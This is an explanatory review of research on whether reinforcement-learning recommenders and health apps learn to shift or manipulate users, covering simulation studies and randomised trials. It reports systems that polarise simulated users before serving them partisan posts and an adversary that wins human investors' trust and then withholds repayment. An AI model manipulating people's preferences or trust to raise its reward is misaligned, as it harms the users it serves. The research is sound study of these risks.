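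Ward and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intent to AI is contentious, and they cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who warns against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for these systems. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) explains the difficulty using a legal definition, under which a person intends an outcome if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Training makes an action more likely if it has led to the outcome before, which arguably supplies the belief. But the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, because a model-free system learns which actions earn reward without learning how the world works, and so has no model for predicting what its actions will cause. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) attributes plans to such systems more readily,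 because their reward estimates for earlier choices include information about later situations.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which examines chatbots under European law, suggests that intent could be inferred from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower standard even for human manipulators, who in her view need only pursue an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. A company that maximised watch time without checking how its feed did so might meet that standard.

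### Four hard cases

The table applies the tests to four systems. Some of the answers depend on what the designers chose to reward.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A walking message the user asked for | Yes | Yes, to make her walk | Low | Unlikely |
| A tutor that sets easier work so that the pupil stays | Yes, if time spent earns reward | Yes, to keep her; no, to slow her learning | High | Depends on the alternative |
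| A feed that shows hostile posts because replies follow | Yes | Yes, to get replies; not necessarily to make users more hostile | Fairly high | Plausible |
| An adviser whose confident display makes a doctor stop checking | Usually no | Usually no | High | Yes, if bad advice gets through |

The walking message meets the tests of incentive and intent, yet few people would call it manipulative, because the user knows the app's goal and has asked for its help. But she may not have agreed to every method. If the app learned to send messages implying that she has let herself down, because she responds best to them, it would be exploiting a weakness she may not know about.

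The tutor intends to keep the pupil, because it would do equally well with harder exercises if she were certain to stay. Her slower progress is a side effect. The easier exercises leave her worse off if she would have finished harder ones, but if those would have made her give up after a week, she may end up knowing more.

A social media feed can have an incentive to influence users even at a horizon of one step, because a post that makes someone angry can prompt a reply. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find it plausible that feeds have learned to promote angry posts in this way, and note that companies have had to deliberately demote them. They add that network effects and supply and demand probably explain part of the spread of such posts.

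The adviser may be the most dangerous of the four, but it is the least like manipulation. A program that learns drug doses from hospital records typically earns reward when patients survive, not when doctors trust it. A human designer usually decides to make the display look confident. If the doctor stops checking the advice, that is a side effect, though the patient suffers the consequences. The case would be more like manipulation if developers rewarded the software whenever doctors accepted its advice, because it would then have an incentive to appear confident whether or not it was right.

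### Compared with what?

Any claim that a system changed someone for the worse requires a comparison, because people change anyway. One possible baseline is the person's life without the system, but for a feed that could mean no social media, a competitor's feed, or the same posts with the newest first. Life without the system is also not necessarily better. A person's views might have become more extreme without the feed, and a pupil might have learned nothing without the tutor.

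In their 2022 paper introducing induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues wanted to know how a person's preferences would develop if she could see and consider all the available content herself. Since nobody can do this, they used a random feed as an approximation, which at least prevents the system from choosing what she sees, and based a training penalty on the comparison. But a random feed also affects people. In their simulation, users' preferences still drifted under the random feed, though they ended up more varied than under engagement-driven feeds. Ashton and Franklin add that some users welcome the changes a recommender causes, and a comparison with random content cannot identify which changes those are.

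A simpler baseline is the person's initial preferences, but using it makes all learning suspect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that serves a user's initial preferences. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in". Serving someone's initial preferences can also make him miserable later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

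The later self has the benefit of experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects, much as Russell does, that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating people into approving of it. For example, a woman might ask her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. If the assistant were rewarded for her future satisfaction, it could soothe her worries about her health until she was content with fast food.

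An example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how much the choice of judge matters. At each step, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he has seen them, he scores being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Who judges | Show conspiracy theories each time | Do nothing |
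|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Only the original Bob would choose to do nothing. A feed that adds up clicks over time resembles the last row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues then describe a mathematically identical case. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to push her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad, and wants it to push her next time too. Many people who side with the original Bob would side with the energised Diana. But a rule that uses only the scores and how they change cannot give both answers, because it cannot distinguish the two cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that designers need to understand why a preference changed before deciding whether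 an AI system should follow it.

Pettigrew proposes a stricter rule, that people must approve of a nudge both before and after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues generalise this into "unambiguous desirability", which requires every version of the person that the system could bring about to rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from helping Diana. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either lead to undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it often did nothing.

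### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking about people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and also dislike that about themselves. People can also have preferences about their future tastes. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to learn to enjoy them. People also care how their tastes change, and usually prefer to develop them by their own choice.

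This baseline can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana wishes, even when tired, that she felt like exercising, the trainer is helping her become who she wants to be, whereas Bob has no wish to believe conspiracy theories. But if Diana is content on the sofa and has no such wish, pushing her to exercise is paternalistic.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should ask permission before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The recommender would first have to predict each item's effect, which is difficult. They also concede that a system could change users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. They consider these more stable than ordinary preferences, since passing a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they leave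 open how easily a system could shift meta-preferences.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest a more modest version, in which a platform asks users how much time they want to spend on it next month and takes the answer into account. They note that a company may lose money by respecting the answer, and that some meta-preferences may be unethical to satisfy.

### When change is the purpose

Some researchers cautiously treat all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm, but this definition would include good teaching. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of an RL system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what pupils believe and would be useless if it didn't act on it. A person can also knowingly ask a system to make her more interested in mathematics. Ashton and Franklin add that preventing people from changing in ways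 they want is also bad, because it can leave them stuck with preferences they would like to lose.

This is a strong argument against forbidding influence altogether, but a good purpose doesn't justify every method. A pupil who asks for help with algebra hasn't agreed to flattery that keeps her online for another hour. Consent is also harder to obtain in education and therapy than in a walking app. A child cannot know how an education will change her, and a patient may begin therapy with the preferences that the treatment is meant to change. Some philosophers, including Paul, go further and argue that people have no rational basis for choosing an experience that will change who they are.

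*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through their interactions with a system. A user's satisfaction therefore doesn't prove that the system respected her wishes, because the system may have shaped them. Teachers and therapists face the same problem with the people they help. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory that resolves this problem, and they are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could too.

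## Experiments on whether algorithms learn to exploit people

The argument that RL systems will learn to change their users assumes that training can find the changes that increase reward. Researchers can test this assumption safely by training a recommender on simulated users whose preferences shift in a known way. In three such simulations, some standard learning methods exploited the shift. Because the researchers built in the shift, these simulations test whether training can find an opportunity to influence people, but not whether real people can be influenced in this way. A fourth project provided some evidence about real people by training software to steer participants in short online games.

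### Short-sighted learners that sacrifice reward

A learner that counts only its immediate reward should never give up reward now to get more later. Krueger and colleagues checked this with two small problems they call unit tests, a programming term for checks on single parts of a program. They made the problems so simple that a learner open to making this trade would almost certainly make it.

In one test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero. The penalty is the square of its error, so the best guess is zero for both. However, if its guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero on the next round. The high guess adds at least 0.25 to the average penalty now but makes the next round easier.

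The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, and its reward is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but it lowers the next reward. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like starting with item B in the earlier feed example.

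In the tests mentioned earlier, short-sighted learners rarely made the sacrifice until Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, population-based training. This failure was more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by chance, and when learners were copied often, which gives that learner's success more chances to spread.

Some populations failed even when the copying took place after every round, so a longer period of assessment cannot fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation between successive moves also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and that earlier move, not the current one, raises its current score.

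The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of 0. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled on cooperating most of the time. The learner usually repeats its last move, so most of the rounds in which it cooperates follow cooperation, and most of those in which it defects follow defection.

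These failures occurred only with an artificial start, which included one made-up memory of a poor result from defecting. Without that start, the learner always ended up defecting. It also had no information about its previous move. With that information, it could have compared the two moves in cases where the previous move was the same, and defecting does better whichever move came before. PEARL, the walking app, has some protection of this kind because its state includes last week's messages.

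Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Placing an article at the top always makes the user more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. The recommender predicts clicks, and the outer loop selects for accuracy. Over 20 trials, the versions with the outer loop became accurate sooner and changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left.

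A more accurate recommender might change its users more for reasons unrelated to the incentive, so Krueger and colleagues compared versions at equal accuracy. The outer loop led to larger changes above 60 per cent accuracy and smaller ones at low accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive. The pattern held when the starting mix of users was roughly even and users came and went faster than their interests changed. Krueger and colleagues call the service "an extremely crude representation of reality".

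### A recommender that polarises its users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a system that openly plans ahead. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 for each click. It keeps count of the posts it has shown from each source and the clicks they received, but it isn't told which of five simulated users it is dealing with. These are their starting probabilities of clicking:

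| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulator multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the chance at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and the centrist does not react. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and others, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. Kasirzadeh and Evans built this effect into the simulator, so the experiment tested only whether the recommender would find it.

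The researchers trained the recommender with a basic form of Q-learning, without the deep neural networks that large-scale systems use. In theory, basic Q-learning converges on the best policy, whereas a deep version might settle on a harmless policy even if polarising users would bring a higher reward. The basic form is therefore suitable for testing whether the best policy polarises people, but it doesn't show whether the methods that companies use would find that policy.

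Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each user. With the two left-wing users, it went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely click on.
3. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often.

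With right-wing users the policy did the reverse. It mostly showed the centrist, whom it could not polarise, posts that matched her existing preferences. This contrast is good evidence that the policy had learned where its actions had an effect. If recommendations had no effect on later clicks, there would be little reason to show a known left-wing user a run of posts when she has a 0.1 chance of clicking each one. The same three phases appeared with four users whose profiles had not been used in training.

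A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had the best average so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy, even though one not designed to polarise users did about as well. But the result also suggests that the polarising strategy added little reward, perhaps partly because ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, which is enough to polarise users somewhat by accident.

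### How far a longer horizon moves users

Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained a short-sighted recommender and a long-horizon one with the same algorithm and the same simulated users. They represented each user's tastes as an angle on a circle, and her engagement with an item depended on how closely the item's angle matched hers. All the users started near 130 degrees.

Two features of these users give the recommender an incentive to shift their tastes. First, their tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to satisfy, so the recommender can shift those tastes by changing the mix of items. Carroll and colleagues adapted this idea from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Second, the users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees, which brings more engagement.

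The table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated runs:

| How the user's choices are scored | Short-sighted | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| By her tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By her tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the tastes she would have had under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement, but its selections had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction but less, so the longer horizon increased an existing influence.

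Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which an RL system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will have this property. In practice, a company does not know the rules that govern its users' tastes, and may not want to let an untrained system practise on those users. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model of the users on records of earlier recommendations and choices. The records contained 10,000 series of ten choices each, and a quarter were set aside for checking. The researchers then trained a long-horizon recommender using only this model.

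When Carroll and colleagues tested this recommender on the original simulated users, it scored 6.40 when judged by the users' tastes at the time and −1.24 when judged by their initial tastes. It had learned to shift the users' tastes without ever interacting with those users. However, the researchers had given the model the correct formula for how users with given tastes choose among items, which a company would not have.

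### Steering real participants

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a similar method on people. For each of three games, they trained a neural network on records of people playing normally to predict a player's next move. They then used RL to train a second program, the "adversary", to steer this network towards a chosen result. Training the adversary on people directly would have taken too long, because people respond slowly and RL needs a great many attempts. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

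| Game | What the adversary controlled | People in the training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | Which choices would win | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target square, against an expected 50% |
| Press a key for one shape but not another | The order of the shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner | How much the partner repaid | 232 | 209 (profit), 155 (fairness) | Higher profit, or a smaller gap in earnings, than with random repayments |

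The 70 per cent in the first row is the average share of a participant's choices that went to the target. After each choice, participants saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so it could not give the target more wins. In simulated games, it got round this limit by rewarding the target early and, once the player had settled on it, placing the other square's wins on rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some players tended to switch back after an unsuccessful try at the other square, so the adversary put a win on that square in the next round, when they would miss it.

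In the key-pressing game, players had to press a key for nine shapes out of ten and hold back for the rest. The adversary had no data on players' responses during the game, so it had to find an order that would increase errors among people in general. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when players made more mistakes with them, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert. The increase of 2.2 errors is modest. The comparison group also seems to have been the earlier participants whose data trained the model, rather than a group randomly assigned at the same time.

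Of the three games, the investment game most closely matches the argument about RL systems. In each of ten rounds, the participant receives 20 units and decides how many to give to the adversary. The adversary receives three times that amount and chooses how much to return. In the other two games, Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded the adversary directly for changing what people did. In this game, they rewarded one version of it only for its own earnings, so gaining the participant's trust was useful only for increasing its later earnings.

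That version learned to repay generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a participant first invested very little, it might repay up to 75 per cent to encourage a larger investment. Like the feed that starts with item B, it gave up reward early because of how this would affect the other party's later behaviour. This cost the participants real money, although each unit was worth only a cent.

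Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to equalize the two players' total earnings. This version also used generous early repayments to encourage larger investments, but then shared the proceeds. A system can therefore learn to influence people whether its objective is selfish or fair.

### The limits of simulated users

The three simulations of recommenders make different assumptions about how people change. Krueger and colleagues assume that seeing a news article on a topic increases a user's interest in it. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that seeing the other side's posts strengthens a user's attachment to their own side. Carroll and colleagues assume that users' preferences drift towards what they expect the feed to provide. Each assumption may be true of some people and some material, but a policy that exploits one could fail under another. If right-wing posts made left-wing users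 more interested in right-wing politics, the three-phase policy would lose the clicks it otherwise gains.

Dezfouli and colleagues measured how much a wrong model of the user can matter. For the game with two squares, they trained one adversary against a Q-learning program instead of a model of people. It got the program to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but got the model of people to do so only 58.1 per cent of the time. The adversary trained on human data reached 76.4 per cent against the model of people but 70 per cent with real participants, possibly because they differed from the people in the training data. The simulation therefore overstated the effect, even in a game with two options and a clear result after every choice.

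A learned model of users can also hide how much a recommender changes them. Carroll and colleagues used their model to estimate how the long-horizon recommender in the table would score by the users' original tastes. The estimate was 1.28, but the true score was −0.08. The model still ranked this recommender below one trained with a penalty for shifting tastes.

The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. Showing the strong-left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 of a click on average. To make up the loss over the other 29 recommendations, that post must raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.40 to slightly above 0.41. The engineer's experiment in the earlier example needed about 38,000 users in each group to detect a change from 0.40 to 0.41. With 300 recommendations, a rise of only 0.001 would be enough, but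 a rise that small is far harder to detect. In a longer series, an algorithm can therefore gain clicks from weaker influence, but that influence is harder to learn.

Only the recommender changes the simulated users' politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest that future simulations include outside influences, more complex preferences, non-political material and longer series of recommendations. They also acknowledge that their experiment is more useful for showing that user tampering can occur than for understanding how it would appear in a real setting.

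### Why the results do not settle the case of deployed systems

Ordinary training methods learned to exploit users in all these experiments, so anyone who doubts that they could do so on a real platform has to explain why they would fail there. There are some plausible reasons. The recommenders in the experiments had very few options, such as three sources or six mixes of items, and each option had a large, consistent effect on later behaviour. A real feed has far more items to choose from, and each one probably has a small effect that varies from person to person.

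A system on a large platform can learn from the records of millions of people, far more than the few hundred per game that Dezfouli and colleagues needed. The kind of influence seen in the investment game seems the easiest to learn, because people responded within one round and every response had a measurable value.

None of the four projects examined a recommender in commercial use. To test one for user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, researchers would need access to its training method and a reliable estimate of how the feed changes users.

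## Health apps that learn which message to send

In the recommender simulations, the researchers decided how users would respond. Developers of health apps have tested RL on real people in randomised trials, with the open aim of changing their behaviour. Participants agreed to receive the messages and could ignore them, so most of the messages count as nudges rather than manipulation. The trials give some idea of how much a learning system can change behaviour and what else it learns.

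### How PEARL chooses a message

Each participant in PEARL's message groups received one pop-up a day, at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. Behavioural scientists wrote the messages, about 155 of them, with some help from language models. The messages fell into six themes, such as planning, ability and social opportunity, each aimed at a different obstacle to walking. The software usually picked the theme and time with the largest predicted increase in steps over the next 24 hours, then drew a message at random from that theme.

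The weekly retraining had to deal with lopsided records, because the software had mostly sent messages that it already rated highly. Lee and colleagues corrected for this with importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded reward by

**probability of that message under the new policy ÷ probability under the old policy**

If the old policy sent a message to such a user 5 per cent of the time and the new one would send it 50 per cent of the time, the recorded reward is multiplied by ten. This correction requires knowing how often the software picked messages at random, which the paper describes inconsistently.

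The study compared the RL group with three others. The control group got no study messages, and the random group got a random theme and time each day. The fixed group got more messages on themes that an initial survey suggested were obstacles, and its rule never changed. Comparing the RL group with the random and fixed groups separates the effect of learning from the effect of getting messages at all.

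### Results of the trials

PEARL enrolled 13,463 adult Fitbit users in the United States who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. They were not paid. The analysis covers 7,711 of them, and their average daily steps were:

| Group | People analysed | Month before | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 1,813 | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random messages | 1,902 | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
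| Fixed rule | 2,003 | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| RL | 1,993 | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

Every group walked more, including the one that got no messages. Spring weather or the decision to join a walking study may explain this, so only the differences between groups are evidence of the messages' effect. In the first month, the RL group gained 296 more steps a day than the control group, 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the fixed group. All three differences were statistically significant.

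In the second month, the RL group was still 210 steps ahead of the control group, but its leads of 147 steps over random messages and 135 over the fixed rule were no longer statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lead over random messages, calculated from the standard error that Lee and colleagues report, runs from roughly −15 to 309 steps. Learning may therefore have had no effect by then, or as large an effect as in the first month.

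Lee and colleagues named four comparisons in advance as the trial's main test, all for the second month, and none was significant. The comparison of RL with no messages was not one of them, although the paper's abstract presents it as one. The fixed rule, which drew on a respected theory of behaviour, did no better than chance.

A smaller trial, DIAMANTE, reported a much larger effect. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. For the adaptive group, the software chose messages by Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible value for the effect of each option and picks the option with the highest draw, so that uncertain options still get tried. This group's daily step count rose by an estimated 3.6 steps each day and was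 606 steps higher by the end, an increase of 19 per cent. The estimated increases were 1.6 per cent for a group that got randomly chosen messages and 3.9 per cent for a control group that got only a weekly question about mood.

The true effect may be smaller than 19 per cent, a figure that comes from a straight line fitted to very variable data. On the first day, the adaptive group averaged 2,277 steps, against 3,471 and 3,701 in the other groups, and a group that starts low by chance tends to rise anyway. However, the fitted starting levels were closer together and did not differ significantly. The model also allowed starting levels to vary between participants, but not trends, which tends to make a difference in trends look more certain than it is. The advantage over the other groups was significant among the 63 people recruited through public clinics in San Francisco, but not among the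 105 recruited online.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, which used RL to choose messages about taking medicine. The trial gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes pill bottles that recorded each opening. The reward was the share of the day's doses taken. Over six months, this averaged 74.3 per cent with RL messages and 67.7 per cent without messages. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap grew from 6.6 percentage points to 13.6, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The estimate is fragile because adjustment doubled it. The trial also had no group with ordinary reminders, so it cannot show whether RL messages work better than any other daily text.

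### Micro-randomised trials

Trials like these compare groups of people over weeks or months. A micro-randomised trial tests only whether sending someone a message now changes what they do next.

The first HeartSteps study randomised its suggestions up to five times a day, at times the user had chosen. It ran for 42 days with 37 adults, as *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes. That makes as many as 210 small experiments per person and 7,770 in all. The effect at decision point t is

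**E[ Y | suggestion sent at t ] − E[ Y | no suggestion at t ]**

where Y is a measure of activity soon afterwards. Both averages cover only moments when the user was available. Someone already out walking, for instance, got no suggestion. Because each person appears on both sides of the comparison, a small study can detect effects that would otherwise disappear among the differences between people. Researchers can also compare the effect in early and late weeks, which is a direct test of habituation, the tendency to respond less to a message as it becomes familiar.

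With this design, a suggestion that moves an evening walk to the afternoon looks like a success if the measured outcome covers only the afternoon. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* is the protocol for HeartSteps II, which lasted a year. Everyone in the study had the app, so it can show whether a suggestion prompts a walk, but not whether a year with the app leaves people more active than a year without it.

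Some designs combine the two approaches. PEARL's random group was a micro-randomised trial inside an ordinary one. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial that will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks each. For the first week, the app will decide at random, with even odds, whether to send each suggestion. RL will then take over for about half of the patients.

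### Choosing whom to call

In India, the charity ARMMAN has used a related method to choose whom to contact instead of which message to send. Its mMitra programme sends automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care to mothers, most of them poor. About 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers can ring mothers to encourage them to keep listening, but they can call only a few hundred of the many thousands each week.

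In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) treat each mother as one arm of a bandit. The arms are "restless" because a mother's listening can change even if nobody calls her. She counts as engaged in a week if she hears more than 30 seconds of at least one message, and each engaged week earns a reward of 1. The software uses earlier records to estimate how likely she is to become or stay engaged if someone calls her and if nobody does.

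It then ranks the mothers by a number called the Whittle index. Suppose someone paid the charity a subsidy for every week in which it did not call a particular mother. Her index is the smallest subsidy at which not calling her would be as good as calling:

**W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)**

Here λ is the subsidy, s is the mother's current state, and Q is the total discounted reward, including the subsidy. Each week, the health workers call the mothers with the highest indices. Unlike PEARL, this system takes into account effects in later weeks.

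Mate and colleagues tested the algorithm for seven weeks on 23,003 mothers. They measured how far the number of engaged mothers fell below its starting level each week and added up the shortfalls. The total was 1,944 in the group that got no calls from the charity. It was 622 (32 per cent) lower in the group where the algorithm chose about 225 mothers a week to call, and 101 lower in the group where workers made the same number of calls in order of enrolment. The difference between the algorithm's group and the group with no calls was significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.044), but the difference between the two calling methods was not (p = 0.098). By these figures, each call the algorithm directed prevented the loss of about 0.4 of a week of listening.

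A later version trained the predictions to improve the choice of mothers rather than to be accurate. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that, in a trial with three groups of 3,000, it cut the shortfall by 31 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the earlier method. ARMMAN put the system into routine use in April 2022, and it has since served more than 350,000 mothers.

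The reward here is engagement, which many social feeds also maximise. The software differs from those feeds in its actions, since it can decide who gets a call but cannot rewrite the health messages to make them more gripping.

The algorithm can, however, leave people out. In the first week of the 2021 study, every call it directed went to a mother who was not engaged, compared with 64 per cent of calls in the fixed order. But the researchers had sorted mothers into 40 clusters, and the algorithm chose from only four of them because it favoured the mothers most likely to respond. A mother whose records suggest she is unlikely to respond may never get a call, even if she needs one most. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) explains that ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so the researchers used education and income to check for unfairness.

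### Which messages the policies came to prefer

PEARL's software learned for itself which theme to favour. In the first week it favoured messages about planning and the benefits of walking, and later it shifted towards messages about ability. Overall it sent 10 per cent more ability messages than the random group received, and 7 per cent more messages in the later time slot. Users also liked the ability messages best, and 90 per cent of the ratings for them were positive. They least liked messages about their surroundings, which often assumed that they had pavements or stairs nearby, but the fixed rule kept sending many of these.

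It is less clear how far the software adapted to individuals. The most influential inputs were age, weight and steps before the study, none of which changed during the study. In the exit survey, 37 per cent of the RL group rated the messages' relevance and customisation favourably, against 27 per cent of the random group. However, 11 per cent of the control group also rated them favourably, although they had received no messages. Chance can also make a policy look personalised, and *Did we personalize?* (2023) addresses this problem by resampling trial data.

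In REINFORCE, the software often chose negative messages at first, which stressed the consequences of skipping medicine, and later moved towards positive ones. The change is welcome, but the same training would have favoured frightening messages if they had led patients to open their bottles more often. The averages do not explain the shift, since patients took 81 per cent of their doses on days with a negative message and 76 per cent on days with a positive one. Because the software chose who got which message, these figures mix the effect of the wording with differences between patients.

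None of this resembles the manipulation that critics of RL fear, probably in part because people wrote or checked every message beforehand, so the software could not compose one that played on a user's guilt. Lee and colleagues suggest that future versions use AI to write messages for each individual, which would remove much of that protection unless someone checked them.

### Habituation and burden

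PEARL's lead over the control group shrank from 296 steps to 210, but the trial does not establish whether people got used to the messages. In a model of the daily data, steps fell by about 4.5 a day in the control group, which received no messages, and by 0.6 a day more in the RL group. The confidence interval for this difference in trend, −3.4 to 2.2, includes zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that the one-day reward contributed to the shrinking lead, because it did not account for messages becoming less effective with repeated use.

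REINFORCE repeated its texts more often. Its 29 patients received an average of about 177 texts each (5,143 in total) but only 28 different ones, so a typical patient saw each text about six times.

DIAMANTE offers the clearest sign of a policy increasing the burden on users. Each day the software could send a message about the user's step count, a motivational message, both or neither. Random selection left out the step-count message on 19.5 per cent of days and the motivational message on 24.3 per cent. The adaptive policy left them out on only 6.0 and 9.3 per cent of days, so its users got about 18 per cent more messages. The reward was based on steps, with no penalty for interrupting users. The 19 per cent result is also harder to interpret, because the adaptive group received more messages as well as different ones. Aguilera and colleagues did not measure whether users read the messages.

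Many such messages probably go unread. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sent 1.12 million personalised health nudges in 12 weeks. Users opened 13.1 per cent of them. People who got nudges walked 2 to 6 per cent more than those who did not. Those who opened more nudges also walked more, but this may be because keen walkers are more willing to open them.

PEARL's one message a day did not seem to burden people enough to make them withdraw. Withdrawal was highest in the control group, at 13.5 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent overall. ARMMAN limited burden with a rule, which works even when the reward does not account for annoyance. The charity discouraged repeat calls, so nobody in its later trial received more than one.

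### Whether the reward stands for health

A gain of 210 steps is about 4 per cent of what PEARL's participants walked before the trial. Lee and colleagues cite research linking modest increases in walking to lower risks of heart disease and death, but that population-level link does not prove that a nudge with an effect this size improves anyone's health. The trial lasted 60 days and its outcomes were steps, engagement and survey answers. The software's reward also did not match the trial's step outcome. The reward was relative to each user's usual steps, so 500 extra steps produced three times as large a reward for someone who usually walks 2,500 as for someone who usually walks 7,500, whereas the trial counted both gains equally.

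The measuring device can also distort the reward. DIAMANTE counted steps with participants' own phones, which record no steps when left on a table. A message about steps might lead someone to carry her phone more, and the software would earn reward even if she walked no further. A pill bottle can record when someone opens it but not whether she swallows the pill, though earlier studies found that the two agree closely.

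Outcomes that are not part of the reward may change differently from the rewarded one. In *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention*, Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2025) examined how DIAMANTE's patients rated communication with their doctors, on a scale from 25 to 100. The change in the adaptive group was 6.3 points worse than in the control group, with a confidence interval from −13.8 to 1.3. This result is too uncertain to count as harm, and the pandemic disrupted care during the trial. However, a system trained on step counts would not have detected such a decline.

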